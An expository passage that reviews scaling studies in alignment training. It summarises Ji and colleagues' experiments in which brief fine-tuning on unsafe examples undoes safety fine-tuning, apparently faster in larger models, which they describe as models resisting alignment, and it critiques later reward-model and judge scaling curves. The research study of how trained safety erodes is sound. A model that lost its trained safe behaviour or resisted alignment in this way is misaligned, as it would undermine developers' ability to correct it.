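Fine-tuning can make a model safer, but a little further fine-tuning on unsafe examples can undo much of the change. Ji and colleagues tested whether this happens faster in larger models, using Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The two tasks were continuing film reviews in a positive tone and answering questions safely. The researchers first trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones.

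In the larger models, performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The researchers call this rebound because they think the model is returning to its behaviour from pretraining. They saw the same pattern in versions of another model, TinyLlama, pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The initial fall was faster in the versions with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training data. The better a model predicts a text, the shorter the encoding can be, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity among datasets. Suppose the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data. They proved that adding a small third dataset then worsens compression of the fine-tuning data about 1,000 times as fast as that of the pretraining data, ignoring constants. They compare this to two springs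 in series, where the weaker one stretches further.

The proof assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together and that the data follow a particular distribution. Developers normally train on one dataset after another, so the proof does not directly apply to fine-tuning a finished assistant.

Another possible explanation for these results is that larger models learn more from a few examples, good or bad. The bad examples taught the opposite of the desired behaviour, so the fast decline may reflect new learning rather than a return to pretraining behaviour. Training on harmless but unrelated text would help separate the two explanations. If larger models still lost their safe behaviour faster, the rebound to pretraining behaviour would be a more convincing explanation.

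A second experiment in the paper shows no clear effect of model size. Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during SFT, then compared the loss when training a later version to imitate an earlier one with the loss in the other direction. The loss was lower going backwards in every case, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. But the difference between the two directions was larger for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B in only four of nine comparisons. The evidence that resistance grows with size therefore comes from the rebound experiment, which used three small models from one family and SFT rather than preference training.

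### Which trends have researchers tested by prediction?

A curve that fits existing results well can still fail for larger models, so a better test is to fit it to small models, predict the result for a larger one and then train that model. Gao and colleagues did something similar for the amount of optimisation when they tested their best-of-n curve on many more responses than they had used to choose it. The trends in model size have weaker support. Dou and colleagues fitted their power law to five models with up to 1 billion parameters. They evaluated the 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter versions by preference accuracy and policy performance, neither of which the curve predicts. Raychev and colleagues state that their formula only describes the runs it was fitted to. It has six coefficients for 16 runs, and they did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

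The largest version of Tulu 3 has 405 billion parameters, nearly five doublings more than the largest judge in the story-writing study. If the formula's gain of 136 points per doubling continued to that size, a judge that large would raise a policy's rating by about 660 points, enough to win 98% of comparisons. Nothing in the data shows that the gains would continue so far. The rating also comes from a 32-billion-parameter judge, which may not be able to recognise improvements beyond its own ability.

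Learning may not be smooth either. In the 72-billion-parameter *WorldPM* run, the training loss suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million comparisons. Wang and colleagues think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier data would not have predicted the drop, but they saw it in only one run, so it may not recur in others.

Studies that vary one factor at a time can also miss how the factors depend on each other. The story-writing study tried different judges only with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and different policies only with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Its formula adds the two effects, so it can't show whether an 8-billion-parameter policy would gain more from a 14-billion-parameter judge than a smaller policy would. If Aouad and colleagues are right that comparisons and KL divergence limit each other, increasing either one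 alone will eventually stop helping. A method that plateaus in one experiment may therefore still improve if another factor grows.
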